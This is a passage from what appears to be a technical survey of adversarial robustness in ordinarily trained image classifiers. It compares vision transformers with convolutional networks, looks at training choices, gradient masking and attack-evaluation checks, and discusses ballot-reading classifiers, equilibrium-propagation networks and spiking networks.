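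The developer of an ordinarily trained network chose no norm or attack budget, so there is no single right budget at which to test it. Its 0% accuracy at 8/255 is useful to someone who expects attacks of that size, but it says little about the network itself, because almost any network with ordinary training would score the same. To compare incidental robustness, a tester has to choose a range of budgets in which ordinary networks still differ and justify that range by the perturbations that matter for the intended use. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 separates VGG-16 from DenseNet-161 by 16 points on ImageNet-100 but leaves almost nothing to compare on CIFAR-10.

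## Which ordinary choices of architecture and training move the curve

Even when a network is never trained against attacks, its architecture, training data, optimizer and regularization (penalties and random changes that keep it from memorizing the training images) can each change its incidental robustness. To measure the effect of one choice, researchers must hold the others fixed and compare networks at attack budgets small enough that the networks still classify some images correctly. Many comparisons of vision transformers with convolutional networks fail one of these conditions, which explains much of the disagreement about how their robustness compares.

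### The dispute over vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond only to local detail. A vision transformer uses attention, which lets each image patch draw on all the others from the first layer. In 2021, several groups tested whether this difference makes transformers harder to attack and reached opposite conclusions.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, concluded that it does. They took publicly available ImageNet networks and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images at several ℓ∞ budgets. The table shows some of their results.

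| Network | Clean | 0.26/255 | 0.77/255 | 2.6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S, distilled (transformer) | 79.3% | 43.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S (transformer with local attention) | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S (convolutional) | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d (convolutional) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first two transformers have a large lead at a quarter of a brightness step, but Swin-S does worse than both convolutional networks. A weaker attack, 40-step PGD at the same budget, would have hidden this, because Swin-S kept 40.0% accuracy under it and ResNet50-32x4d only 28.2%.

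Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also found transformers more robust. Under 20-step PGD at 0.3/255, ViT-B/16 had 36.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 13.7%. Mixer-L/16, which resembles a transformer but has no attention, also beat ResNet-50 at 0.3/255. At 0.1/255 it was behind, with 58.9% accuracy to ResNet-50's 64.2%, because its clean accuracy on these images was lower. It had fallen 21 points from 80.0%, while ResNet-50 had fallen 29 points from 93.0%.

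Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found no advantage for transformers. Transformers, ordinary ResNets and large pre-trained ResNets all scored 0% under their two strongest attacks, at budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. But the ImageNet budget was about twenty times the one at which ViT-S/16 had already fallen to 6%, so the test could not have detected the kind of difference that Shao and colleagues reported. Liu and colleagues, who built ARES-Bench, also attribute the conflicting results to different budgets.

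Budgets explain why one group saw a gap and another didn't, but not what caused it. Model size and pre-training data are unlikely causes. The ViT-S/16 in the table has about twice as many parameters as ResNet50-32x4d, and its developers pre-trained it on 14 million images. But the distilled DeiT-S, which is slightly smaller than ResNet50-32x4d and used no extra images, was still 30 points ahead. Two convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images scored only 6.5% and 8.1%. The training recipe could still be the cause, since each network's developers had tuned their own.

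### Matching size and recipe

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have about 22 and 25 million parameters, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Their clean accuracies were 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, it fell to 0% for both.

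The 4.3-point lead is far smaller than the distilled DeiT-S's 30-point lead over ResNet50-32x4d under the same attack and budget. The lead shrank mostly because the transformer's accuracy under attack was 21 points lower in the matched test. Bai and colleagues had cut DeiT training from the usual 300 epochs to 100, removed several kinds of regularization, and did not use distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs. Any of these changes, or differences in preprocessing, could have contributed. On this evidence, a transformer's training may affect its robustness more than its architecture does.

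The paper is best known for claiming that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks, but this claim rests largely on adversarially trained networks. With adversarial training, ResNet-50's robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 26.4% to 35.5%, level with DeiT-S, when Bai and colleagues replaced its activation function with the smoother one that DeiT-S uses. With ordinary training, they found that the transformer had a small lead. The sampling error on that lead is only about a quarter of a percentage point with 50,000 test images, although this does not cover variation between training runs.

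The ordinary training recipes were not fully matched either. DeiT-S trained with the AdamW optimizer and three strong kinds of augmentation, while ResNet-50 used a simpler optimizer, SGD, and none of the three. In a separate test, with an attack that pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with the same three augmentations raised its accuracy to 48.6%, which closed the gap. One of them, CutMix, replaces part of a training image with a piece of another, and it raised accuracy by 29.4 points on its own. CutMix alters images in much the same way as the attack does, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to small changes spread over all the pixels.

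The largest matched comparison is the RobustART benchmark, for which Tang, Gong and colleagues (*Robust ART*, 2021) trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation. They concluded that transformers resist attacks better and convolutional networks cope better with natural corruptions. Their main attack score combines several attacks and counts only images that the network classified correctly beforehand. At the smallest attack budgets, which include 0.5/255 in ℓ∞, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% and the convolutional Wide ResNet-101-2 scored 9.6%.

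Scoring only the correctly classified images favours networks with low clean accuracy, and ViT-B/16 classified just 66.7% of clean images correctly. Over all images, its accuracy under attack is 14.8%, still higher than the convolutional network's, which is at most 9.6%.

The two matched studies agree on the direction for attacks against ordinary networks, and their headline conclusions conflict mainly because one relies on adversarially trained networks. Architecture also matters within each family. Tang and colleagues found that Wide ResNet-101-2 scored 36.6% under PGD at 0.5/255, while RepVGG-B3, another convolutional network of nearly the same size and clean accuracy, scored 23.7%. Swin transformers again behaved more like convolutional networks.

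The studies do disagree about corruptions. On ImageNet-C, Bai and colleagues report an error score of 48.0 for DeiT-S and 57.9 for ResNet-50, so the transformer is well ahead. Tang and colleagues report scores where higher is better, with 30.0 for ViT-B/16 and 41.4 for ResNet-50. (Both studies call their measure mCE, but Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7, so these figures are probably plain average error and accuracy rates, without the division by AlexNet's errors.)

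Augmentation can explain this conflict. When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe tuned for transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score to 41.5, level with ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues instead searched for the augmentations that helped ResNet-50 most. Its error score fell to 52.3, still 4.3 points worse than DeiT-S. The shared recipe in RobustART had therefore put the transformer at a disadvantage.

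A researcher can match networks by giving them all the same training recipe or by giving each the recipe that suits it best. Shao and colleagues defend the second approach because a common setting may favour some architectures, as it did here. The first is not fully achievable because Transformers fail to train properly with SGD. Tang and colleagues therefore used AdamW for them, with a weight decay 500 times as large as for the convolutional networks. A matched experiment can rule out the factors it equalizes, such as size or training time, as causes of a gap, but it cannot separate the effect of an architecture from the effect of the settings it requires.

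### Attacks that suit one architecture

Even if the models were trained the same way, the choice of attack could bias the comparison. Shao and colleagues split PGD perturbations into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies) and added only one part to each image. When they raised the budget from 0.26/255 to 2.6/255, the coarse part lowered the accuracy of both ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d by 16 points. With the fine part, accuracy fell by 33 points for the transformer and 44 for the convolutional network. They concluded that transformers are more robust because they rely less on fine detail. But PGD had not optimized the coarse part to work alone, so a different attack might exploit coarse patterns better.

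Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked images through their Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. Their phase attack shifts the waves instead of changing pixel values directly. ResNets were most vulnerable to the pixel version of the attack, and ViT and Swin transformers to the phase version. At moderate perturbation sizes, the phase attack fooled transformers more often than ResNets, reversing the usual ranking.

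Kim and colleagues compared attacks at equal values of an image quality measure that depends only on the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. A pixel attack can in principle produce every image that a phase attack can. The phase attack fooled the transformers on more images at the same length, so the pixel attacks must have missed some perturbations that would have worked, and they overestimated the transformers' ℓ2 robustness. The phase attack did not reveal a similar overestimate for the ResNets.

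The effect seems to fade for very small perturbations. Once the typical change per pixel value fell below about one brightness step, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets under the phase attack and more robust under the pixel attack. The matched comparison of DeiT-S with ResNet-50 used changes of a quarter of a step. Its 4.3-point gap could still be partly an artefact, since AutoAttack also searches over pixel values. But these experiments give no reason to expect the ranking to reverse at that size.

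### Augmentation, pre-training and other training choices

Several training choices help much more against corruptions than against attacks. The tuned recipe for ViT-B/16, which includes Mixup and other augmentations, raised the ImageNet-C score by 11.5 points. It also raised accuracy on clean images, the left end of the attack curve, by more than eight points. It barely changed the curve at the budget used for the combined attacks, where accuracy over all images fell from 14.8% to 14.0%. The score under combined attacks fell more, from 22.3% to 18.7%, because it is a share of the images classified correctly before the attack, and the recipe increased the number of those images.

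Tang and colleagues also tested networks with and without individual techniques. In the table, AugMix means training on blends of several distorted copies of an image, dropout means randomly disabling parts of the network during training, and weight averaging means using an average of the weights from many training steps. Attack scores again count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Where the table gives a direction instead of a number, it shows the general pattern that Tang and colleagues report for such networks.

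| Change in training | Network | Attack score | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ResNet-50 | usually lower | 41.4 → 44.3 |
| AugMix | Mixer-B/16 | usually lower | 26.6 → 40.3 |
| Dropout | ViT-B/16 | usually slightly lower | 29.9 → 40.5 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50 | lower | 41.4 → 42.7 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | lower | 29.9 → 50.2 |
| Weight averaging | RegNetX-3200M | 19.6% → 24.2% | slightly lower |
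| AdamW instead of SGD | MobileNetV3 | 11.4% → 21.6% | 30.2 → 36.5 |

The weight-averaging figures are for a PGD-like attack at 0.5/255. AdamW improved small networks such as MobileNetV3 on both measures but usually made ResNets worse on both, so an optimizer's effect on one architecture poorly predicts its effect on another.

In results from Benz and colleagues, pre-training on ImageNet-21K seems to have raised the start of ViT-B/16's attack curve without making it less steep. The transformer's accuracy on clean images was 90.7% with pre-training and 85.6% without it. At 0.3/255, the gap was about the same, with accuracies of 36.4% and 31.7%, but at 0.5/255 it was down to 0.6 points. The comparison is rough, since the two versions come from different developers and their training recipes may differ in other ways.

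Some apparent gains may come from the attack failing. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly uncertain instead of completely confident, raised Mixer-B/16's score under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%. Yet the standard recipe in RobustART already includes label smoothing, and Mixer-B/16 trained that way scored only 0.1% when Tang and colleagues combined all their attacks at the middle budgets. The combination includes attacks in other norms, which may account for part of the drop, but gradient masking could plausibly explain the rest.

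Among training methods, sharpness-aware minimization was associated with the largest difference in robustness, and that difference persisted under AutoAttack. The method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It counts as ordinary training because it alters the weights during training, not the images. Shao and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 trained this way kept 59.8% accuracy at 0.26/255 and 26.0% at 0.77/255, compared with 39.8% and 5.4% for the usual version. Clean accuracy differed by only one point. Only the usual version had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

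### Width and weight decay

A wider network has more channels in each layer. In the ImageNet-100 tests by Klabunde and colleagues, the ordinary Wide ResNet-50-2 scored 5.5 points higher than the narrower ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The difference in clean accuracy accounts for at most 1.5 of those points. Tang and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust in most families, but this did not hold reliably among MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 networks, whose versions differ mainly in width.

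Larger EfficientNets were less robust to ℓ∞ attacks and more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. They also take larger images, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why they are less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. In a linear classifier, the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows with the number of pixel values. In another experiment with hundreds of related networks, robustness to attack also fell as the input size grew.

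Weight decay penalizes large weights. RobustART's comparison of architectures cannot isolate its effect, because the optimizer changed along with it. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They fixed the overall size of each layer's weights throughout training, and networks with larger weights were less robust. This suggests that stronger weight decay could help, but not by how many accuracy points. Smaller weights also don't guarantee robustness, because shrinking them can simply scale down all the scores, which changes no prediction.

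### Compression and sparsity

Developers often want networks they can shrink after training, for instance by deleting whole neurons. They can prepare for this by training with a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few neurons. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this concentration makes a network easier to attack.

Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and stretches perturbations by a factor of 1 in each of 100 perpendicular directions. Now suppose training compresses the layer, so that it stretches perturbations by a factor of 5 in four directions and reduces them to zero in the other 96. The sum of the squared factors is 100 in both cases. An attacker who finds one of the four strong directions would get five times the effect at this layer from a perturbation of the same size. The average effect of random noise would not change, because noise spreads over all 100 directions and its root-mean-square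 stretch is 1 in both cases.

Barsbey and colleagues found that robustness fell as compressibility rose in several kinds of ordinarily trained networks, including a fully connected network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They give exact figures for two pre-trained transformers that they fine-tuned with increasingly strong penalties. The attack budget was apparently 2/255, which they usually use for fine-tuned networks.

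| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The starting values of about 38% for these two networks could reflect some adversarial fine-tuning or just the benefit of pre-training. Another ViT in the same study, trained on CIFAR-10 without any attacked images, scored only 11.1% at 2/255, and including 5% attacked images in training raised that to 33.3%.

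A weak penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in either network. At the strongest setting, Swin lost 30 points of accuracy under attack but only 1.4 points on clean images, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would hardly have noticed a change.

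## Networks said to be robust by design, and what re-testing found

Ordinary choices of architecture and training mostly change the attack curve at small budgets. Some designers claim much greater robustness for networks built on unusual principles, in one case over 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. These claims depend heavily on the attack used, because an attack that fails for technical reasons produces the same curve as a network that resists it.

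### How gradient masking arises

Robust accuracy at a given budget depends only on the labels the network gives to inputs within that budget. The success of a gradient attack also depends on how the network's scores change as the input changes. If a design makes the gradients less useful to the attack but leaves the labels the same, the attack finds fewer of the errors, and the measured robust accuracy rises even though the true robust accuracy has not changed.

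The linear classifier for cats and ships shows how this can happen. Its cat image had a score of 0.5, and a change of little more than 4/255 per pixel value was enough to change the answer to "ship". If the developer multiplies all the weights and the bias by 400, the score becomes 200, but every prediction stays the same and the same small change still changes the answer. The cross-entropy loss for this image is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, and its gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + eˢ). That factor is 0.38 at a score of 0.5 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at a score of 200. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the second value to zero, because they cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged, and the tester would record the image as robust at every budget.

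Randomness can have a similar effect. If a network adds fresh noise to its input on every run, the gradient also changes, and successive attack steps may point in unrelated directions and cancel out. To deal with this, testers average the gradient over many runs at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

Some networks include a step, such as rounding or a threshold, whose output stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. A tester can use the real step to compute the prediction and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. In a typical case described in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), one group reported that compressing images as JPEG files before classification was a very effective defence, and another group then bypassed it completely by writing a differentiable version of JPEG.

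### Checking the attack

Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range lets an attacker turn every image the same solid grey. The network must then give all of them the same label, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. A budget of 255/255 is unlimited, because the attacker can replace any image with any other. Accuracy should then be zero unless the network gives every possible image the same label. For any other network, accuracy above zero at this budget means the attack has failed, however robust the network is at smaller budgets.

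An attack has run long enough only if adding more steps would not help much. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds on more images. They say attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some networks have required a million.

A black-box attack should not succeed more often than a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If an attack without gradients fools the network on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradients were probably misleading. Testers should compare the attacks image by image, since two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different images. This check is less useful for networks with built-in randomness, because the randomness also interferes with most gradient-free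 attacks.

Finally, a tester can try the attack on a network known to make errors on inputs close to the test images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester replaces and retrains only the network's last layer, so that every test image has a nearby input with a different label. The rest of the network, including anything that might mask its gradients, stays the same. If the original attack misses some of these planted errors, it is too weak to support a claim that the original network is robust.

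If any of these checks fails, something is wrong with the attack, but passing them all is weaker evidence that the attack is sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item on their own much longer checklist. They therefore consider adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies the network, considers why a standard attack might fail on it, and changes the attack accordingly.

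### Ballot readers with no defence at all

Gradient masking can appear in a network whose developer never tried to make it robust. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tested six ordinarily trained classifiers that decide from a 40-by-50-pixel scan whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One training set had only blank and filled bubbles. A larger one also had artificial marginal marks, which are close to the point where an optical scanner switches from "blank" to "marked".

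The attack was the adaptive PGD used in AutoAttack, run on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the network had classified correctly. The table shows accuracy with the usual cross-entropy loss and with a loss equal to the difference between the network's two scores.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with marginal marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
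| ResNet-20, with marginal marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network, with marginal marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Small convolutional network, with marginal marks | Score difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

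With cross-entropy, all three networks fail the unlimited-budget check. One curve rises as the budget grows, and another is flat at 100%. A reader who saw only the flat curve up to 64/255 might conclude that the network was extremely robust.

The cause is the same as in the example with the enlarged weights. For one mark, ResNet-20 gave scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability it assigned to "blank" was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero. The gradient at the last layer is the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, multiplied by the weights, so it was exactly zero. For a similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability of "blank" was about 10⁻¹⁶. This still gave a nonzero gradient, which was enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign.

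The number of images with zero gradients closely matches the number that falsely appeared robust. In a separate run of PGD on the small convolutional network, 498 of 500 marked bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, and none of the blank ones did. With cross-entropy, that network's accuracy stopped falling at 49.8%, or 498 of 1,000 images. The images still classified correctly at that point are probably marked bubbles that the attack never changed. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, all 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step, and measured accuracy was 100% at every budget.

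The score difference involves no exponentials, so it doesn't go flat when the network is very confident. With that loss, all the networks fell to 0% at 255/255. The paper describes this as the first known case of gradient masking in classifiers without any defence. Tests of incidental robustness should therefore include the same checks as tests of defences.

Some of the tolerance survived the better attack. The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks had 92.1% accuracy at 32/255, where an ordinary CIFAR-10 network would have 0%. Blank and filled bubbles look very different, so a boundary between them can lie far from both. Training with marginal marks probably moved the boundary closer, and the same architecture then had 0% accuracy at 4/255. But the network trained on clear marks would be unsuitable for real ballots, because it classified only 79% of images correctly in a validation set that included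 marginal marks. One architecture, VGG-16, showed the opposite pattern, with 13.7% accuracy at 8/255 after training on clear marks and 100% after training with marginal ones.

Even high robust accuracy may be too low for reading ballots. In the paper's example, a race has a 2% margin and 12% of voters leave the choice blank. If altered bubbles appeared on every ballot, an attacker could shift the result by about 2.5 points against a network with 90% robust accuracy.

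### Networks trained with equilibrium propagation

In most image classifiers, information flows only from the input to the output. In a network trained with equilibrium propagation, a method from 2017, neighbouring layers are connected in both directions, and activity passes back and forth until it settles into a steady state. The network reads its answer from that state. During training, the developer lets the network settle while pushing its output slightly towards the correct answer, then slightly away from it. Each weight changes in proportion to

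(1/2β) · [∂Φ/∂θ at the state pushed towards the answer − ∂Φ/∂θ at the state pushed away],

where θ is the weight, β is the strength of the push and Φ is a function that describes the energy of the whole network. Each update depends only on the activity of the layers that the weight connects, which makes the method attractive for low-power, brain-like hardware.

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, argue that these models should be naturally robust. If a range of similar starting points all lead to the same steady state, the network will remove a small perturbation as it settles. This hypothesis is reasonable but does not specify how wide the range is, and they leave that measurement to future work. They note that deep equilibrium models, which also settle to a fixed point, turned out not to be robust by themselves.

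They trained a network with four convolutional layers this way and compared it with a similar network trained by ordinary backpropagation, two adversarially trained versions and a vision transformer. Averaged over all attacks and attack strengths on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 58% for the new network, 43% for the plain one, and 60% and 61% for the adversarially trained ones. On unattacked images, the new and plain networks both scored 88%, while the adversarially trained ones scored 82% and 74%.

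The PGD attack used 20 steps, each one-eighth of the budget. Attacks this short can work well, but this one seems to have been weak. The plain network had 31% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.31, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Klabunde and colleagues tested had less than 3% at the smaller budget of 0.25. Differences in architecture may explain some of this gap. The budget may also have been applied to normalized images, which would make the actual perturbations several times smaller than stated.

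Mansingh and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They reasoned that if the gradient vanished as the network approached its steady state, an attack that followed more of the settling process might do worse. Instead, the attack did better as it followed more settling steps, up to about 60, after which the results stopped changing. They also found that black-box attacks did not beat white-box ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the gradient-free Square Attack left 47% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 15%. These results make one kind of masking unlikely. Neither check varied the number of attack steps, so the results don't show that 20 steps were enough.

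Averaging accuracy across attacks can also overstate robustness, because a weak attack's result raises the score even when a stronger attack has already fooled the network. An attacker can choose the best attack for each image. At 8/255, averaging Square Attack with AutoAttack would give 31%, although the network's accuracy is at most 15% and Square Attack is already one of AutoAttack's four components. The published means also don't match the averages of the accuracies listed for individual attacks and strengths, which are 0.49 for the new network, 0.26 for the plain one, and 0.50 and 0.53 for the adversarially trained ones. The published means probably include other values.

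The comparison changes when only the AutoAttack results are considered. The table uses CIFAR-100 because the new network's CIFAR-10 figures under AutoAttack are identical to its figures under PGD in a different norm, which looks like a copying error.

| Network, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | Published mean, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | 67% | 38% | 15% | 7% | 7% | 0.33 |
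| Vision transformer | 59% | 35% | 15% | 8% | 7% | 0.31 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 51% | 27% | 10% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2, 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 51% | 28% | 17% | 0.45 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2, 1.0 | 56% | 57% | 51% | 35% | 26% | 0.46 |

In the published means, equilibrium propagation is almost as robust as adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it does clearly better than the plain network at perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 3/255, barely better at 5/255, and no better at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks do far better than both at every size from 3/255 upward.

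Much of the difference between the two comparisons comes from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small perturbation without a fixed budget. At its strongest setting on CIFAR-100, it left the equilibrium propagation network with 29% accuracy, compared with 2% for the plain network and 4% to 5% for the adversarially trained ones. An attack without a limit should fool a network on every image, so this result fails the unlimited-budget check. It may reflect gradient masking or unsuitable attack settings, since the vision transformer also kept 21% accuracy under the attack on CIFAR-10. Without this attack, the listed accuracies on CIFAR-100 average 34% for the equilibrium propagation network, about halfway between 25% for the plain network and 44% to 46% for the adversarially trained ones.

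No independent group appears to have re-tested these networks. In *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models* (2025), three of the original researchers trained ordinary one-way networks to imitate the steady states and reported similar robustness under white-box and black-box attacks. If that holds up, it would be good evidence against masking by the settling process, because one-way networks do not settle. So far, the evidence supports some extra tolerance at very small budgets, but a longer attack adapted to these networks could still reduce it.

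### Spiking networks and the choice of gradient

Neurons in a spiking neural network communicate through pulses, as neurons in the brain do. Each one keeps a running total of its input, called its membrane potential:

Uₜ = βUₜ₋₁ + Xₜ,

where Xₜ is the new input at time t and β, which is less than 1, makes older input fade. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Several early studies reported that these networks were inherently robust to gradient attacks.

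A spike is all or nothing, so a small change in a neuron's potential almost never changes whether it fires. The true gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere. To train the network, developers use a surrogate gradient, which treats the jump as a smooth slope. Testers need a surrogate too, and their choice can determine how robust the network appears.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the surrogate has a slope of 1 within 0.5 of the threshold and 0 elsewhere. For a neuron with a potential of 0.3, the surrogate gradient is zero, so the attack treats the pixels that feed the neuron as irrelevant, even though raising its potential by 0.7 would make it fire. A wider surrogate would include this neuron, but also many others that no permitted perturbation could affect. Since no single surrogate is correct, a tester has to try several.

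Developers can often ignore this problem during training, because spiking networks learn well with many different surrogates. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) pointed out that attacks need more precise gradients, and compared white-box attacks that used different surrogates. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) observed that layers pass on information mainly through how often neurons fire, so it computed gradients from average firing rates instead of individual spikes. This attack was stronger than the usual one and less sensitive to the neurons' settings. The study concluded that the most common type of spiking neuron is not secure enough.

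By 2025, several groups had recognized that the usual test can make networks look more robust than they are. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network with the surrogate used in its training can give a false sense of security. It proposes running each attack separately with several surrogates and counting an image as robust only if every attempt fails. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts the surrogate to each neuron's potential, which directly addresses the problem in the example.

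Some spiking networks are trained with local learning rules that replace the exact backward pass with random feedback connections. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that attacks that use gradients from these rules can be ineffective, because the random connections give poor information about how the output depends on the image. The study therefore computed attack gradients through a substitute network. Equilibrium propagation is also a local learning rule, but Mansingh and colleagues attacked their networks with exact gradients, so their results do not have this problem.

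The broadest re-test so far, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), combined a remedy for vanishing surrogate gradients with a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Its attacks succeeded substantially more often than earlier ones across different network designs, neuron types and forms of adversarial training. It concluded that researchers had significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks, including adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained networks therefore also need to be tested with better attacks.

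Designers of new spiking defences now commonly report checks for masking, but those checks have limits. The defence in *MPD-SGR* (2025) passed several of them. For example, single-step attacks did not beat iterative ones, and larger budgets made attacks stronger. The tests computed gradients both through individual spikes and through firing rates, which is better than using only one method. However, if all the attacks follow similarly poor gradients, they can miss the same errors and still rank in the expected order. Two of the four attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method, are also nearly identical, and Carlini and colleagues advise against counting such pairs as separate evidence.

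The same change to a network can increase both true robustness and gradient masking. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a defence that pushes each neuron's potential away from its threshold and adds noise to the firing. The paper argues, correctly, that a neuron far from its threshold is harder to flip. But such a neuron also tends to have a surrogate gradient close to zero, and noise makes gradients less reliable. A tester who sees higher accuracy under an ordinary gradient attack therefore cannot tell how much of the gain comes from robustness and how much from masking. An attack that uses wider surrogates and averages over the noise would help to separate the two.

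*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) shows that conclusions about an object detector's robustness can depend heavily on the length of the attack and on what the tester counts. Kang and Baek attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. They measured mean average precision, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that rewards correct boxes with correct labels. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.042, but the network still reported 71% as many objects as before. Under the same attack, a related non-spiking detector lost 99.6% of its detections. A safety monitor that only counted detections could therefore miss the spiking network's failure.

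Kang and Baek argue that this is a distinct kind of failure and not a product of gradient masking. One of their arguments is that more attack steps removed more detections, so the gradients must carry useful information. But the attack was meant to lower the network's confidence in its detections, and the results suggest that ten steps were too few to do this well. The attack removed 75% of detections at 2/255 but only 29% at 8/255, even though every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. With 100 steps of a stronger attack, the share rose to 89%. Accuracy did collapse, since the longer attack left the score at 0.056, but so many false detections seem to have survived largely because the original attack stopped early.

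This detector's accuracy shows little sign of a robustness advantage. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it lost 92% of its original score, while the non-spiking detector lost 96%. At 2/255 it lost 59%, so it kept some tolerance to small perturbations. For spiking classifiers, re-testing has lowered the measured accuracy under attack but has not ruled out that the true accuracy is lower still.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

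"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, has the best-documented re-test of the three. It gives a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added to each copy before and after resizing. Small classifiers attached to several layers each score all the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is its third-highest result across the layers, so one or two layers with extreme scores cannot determine the answer.

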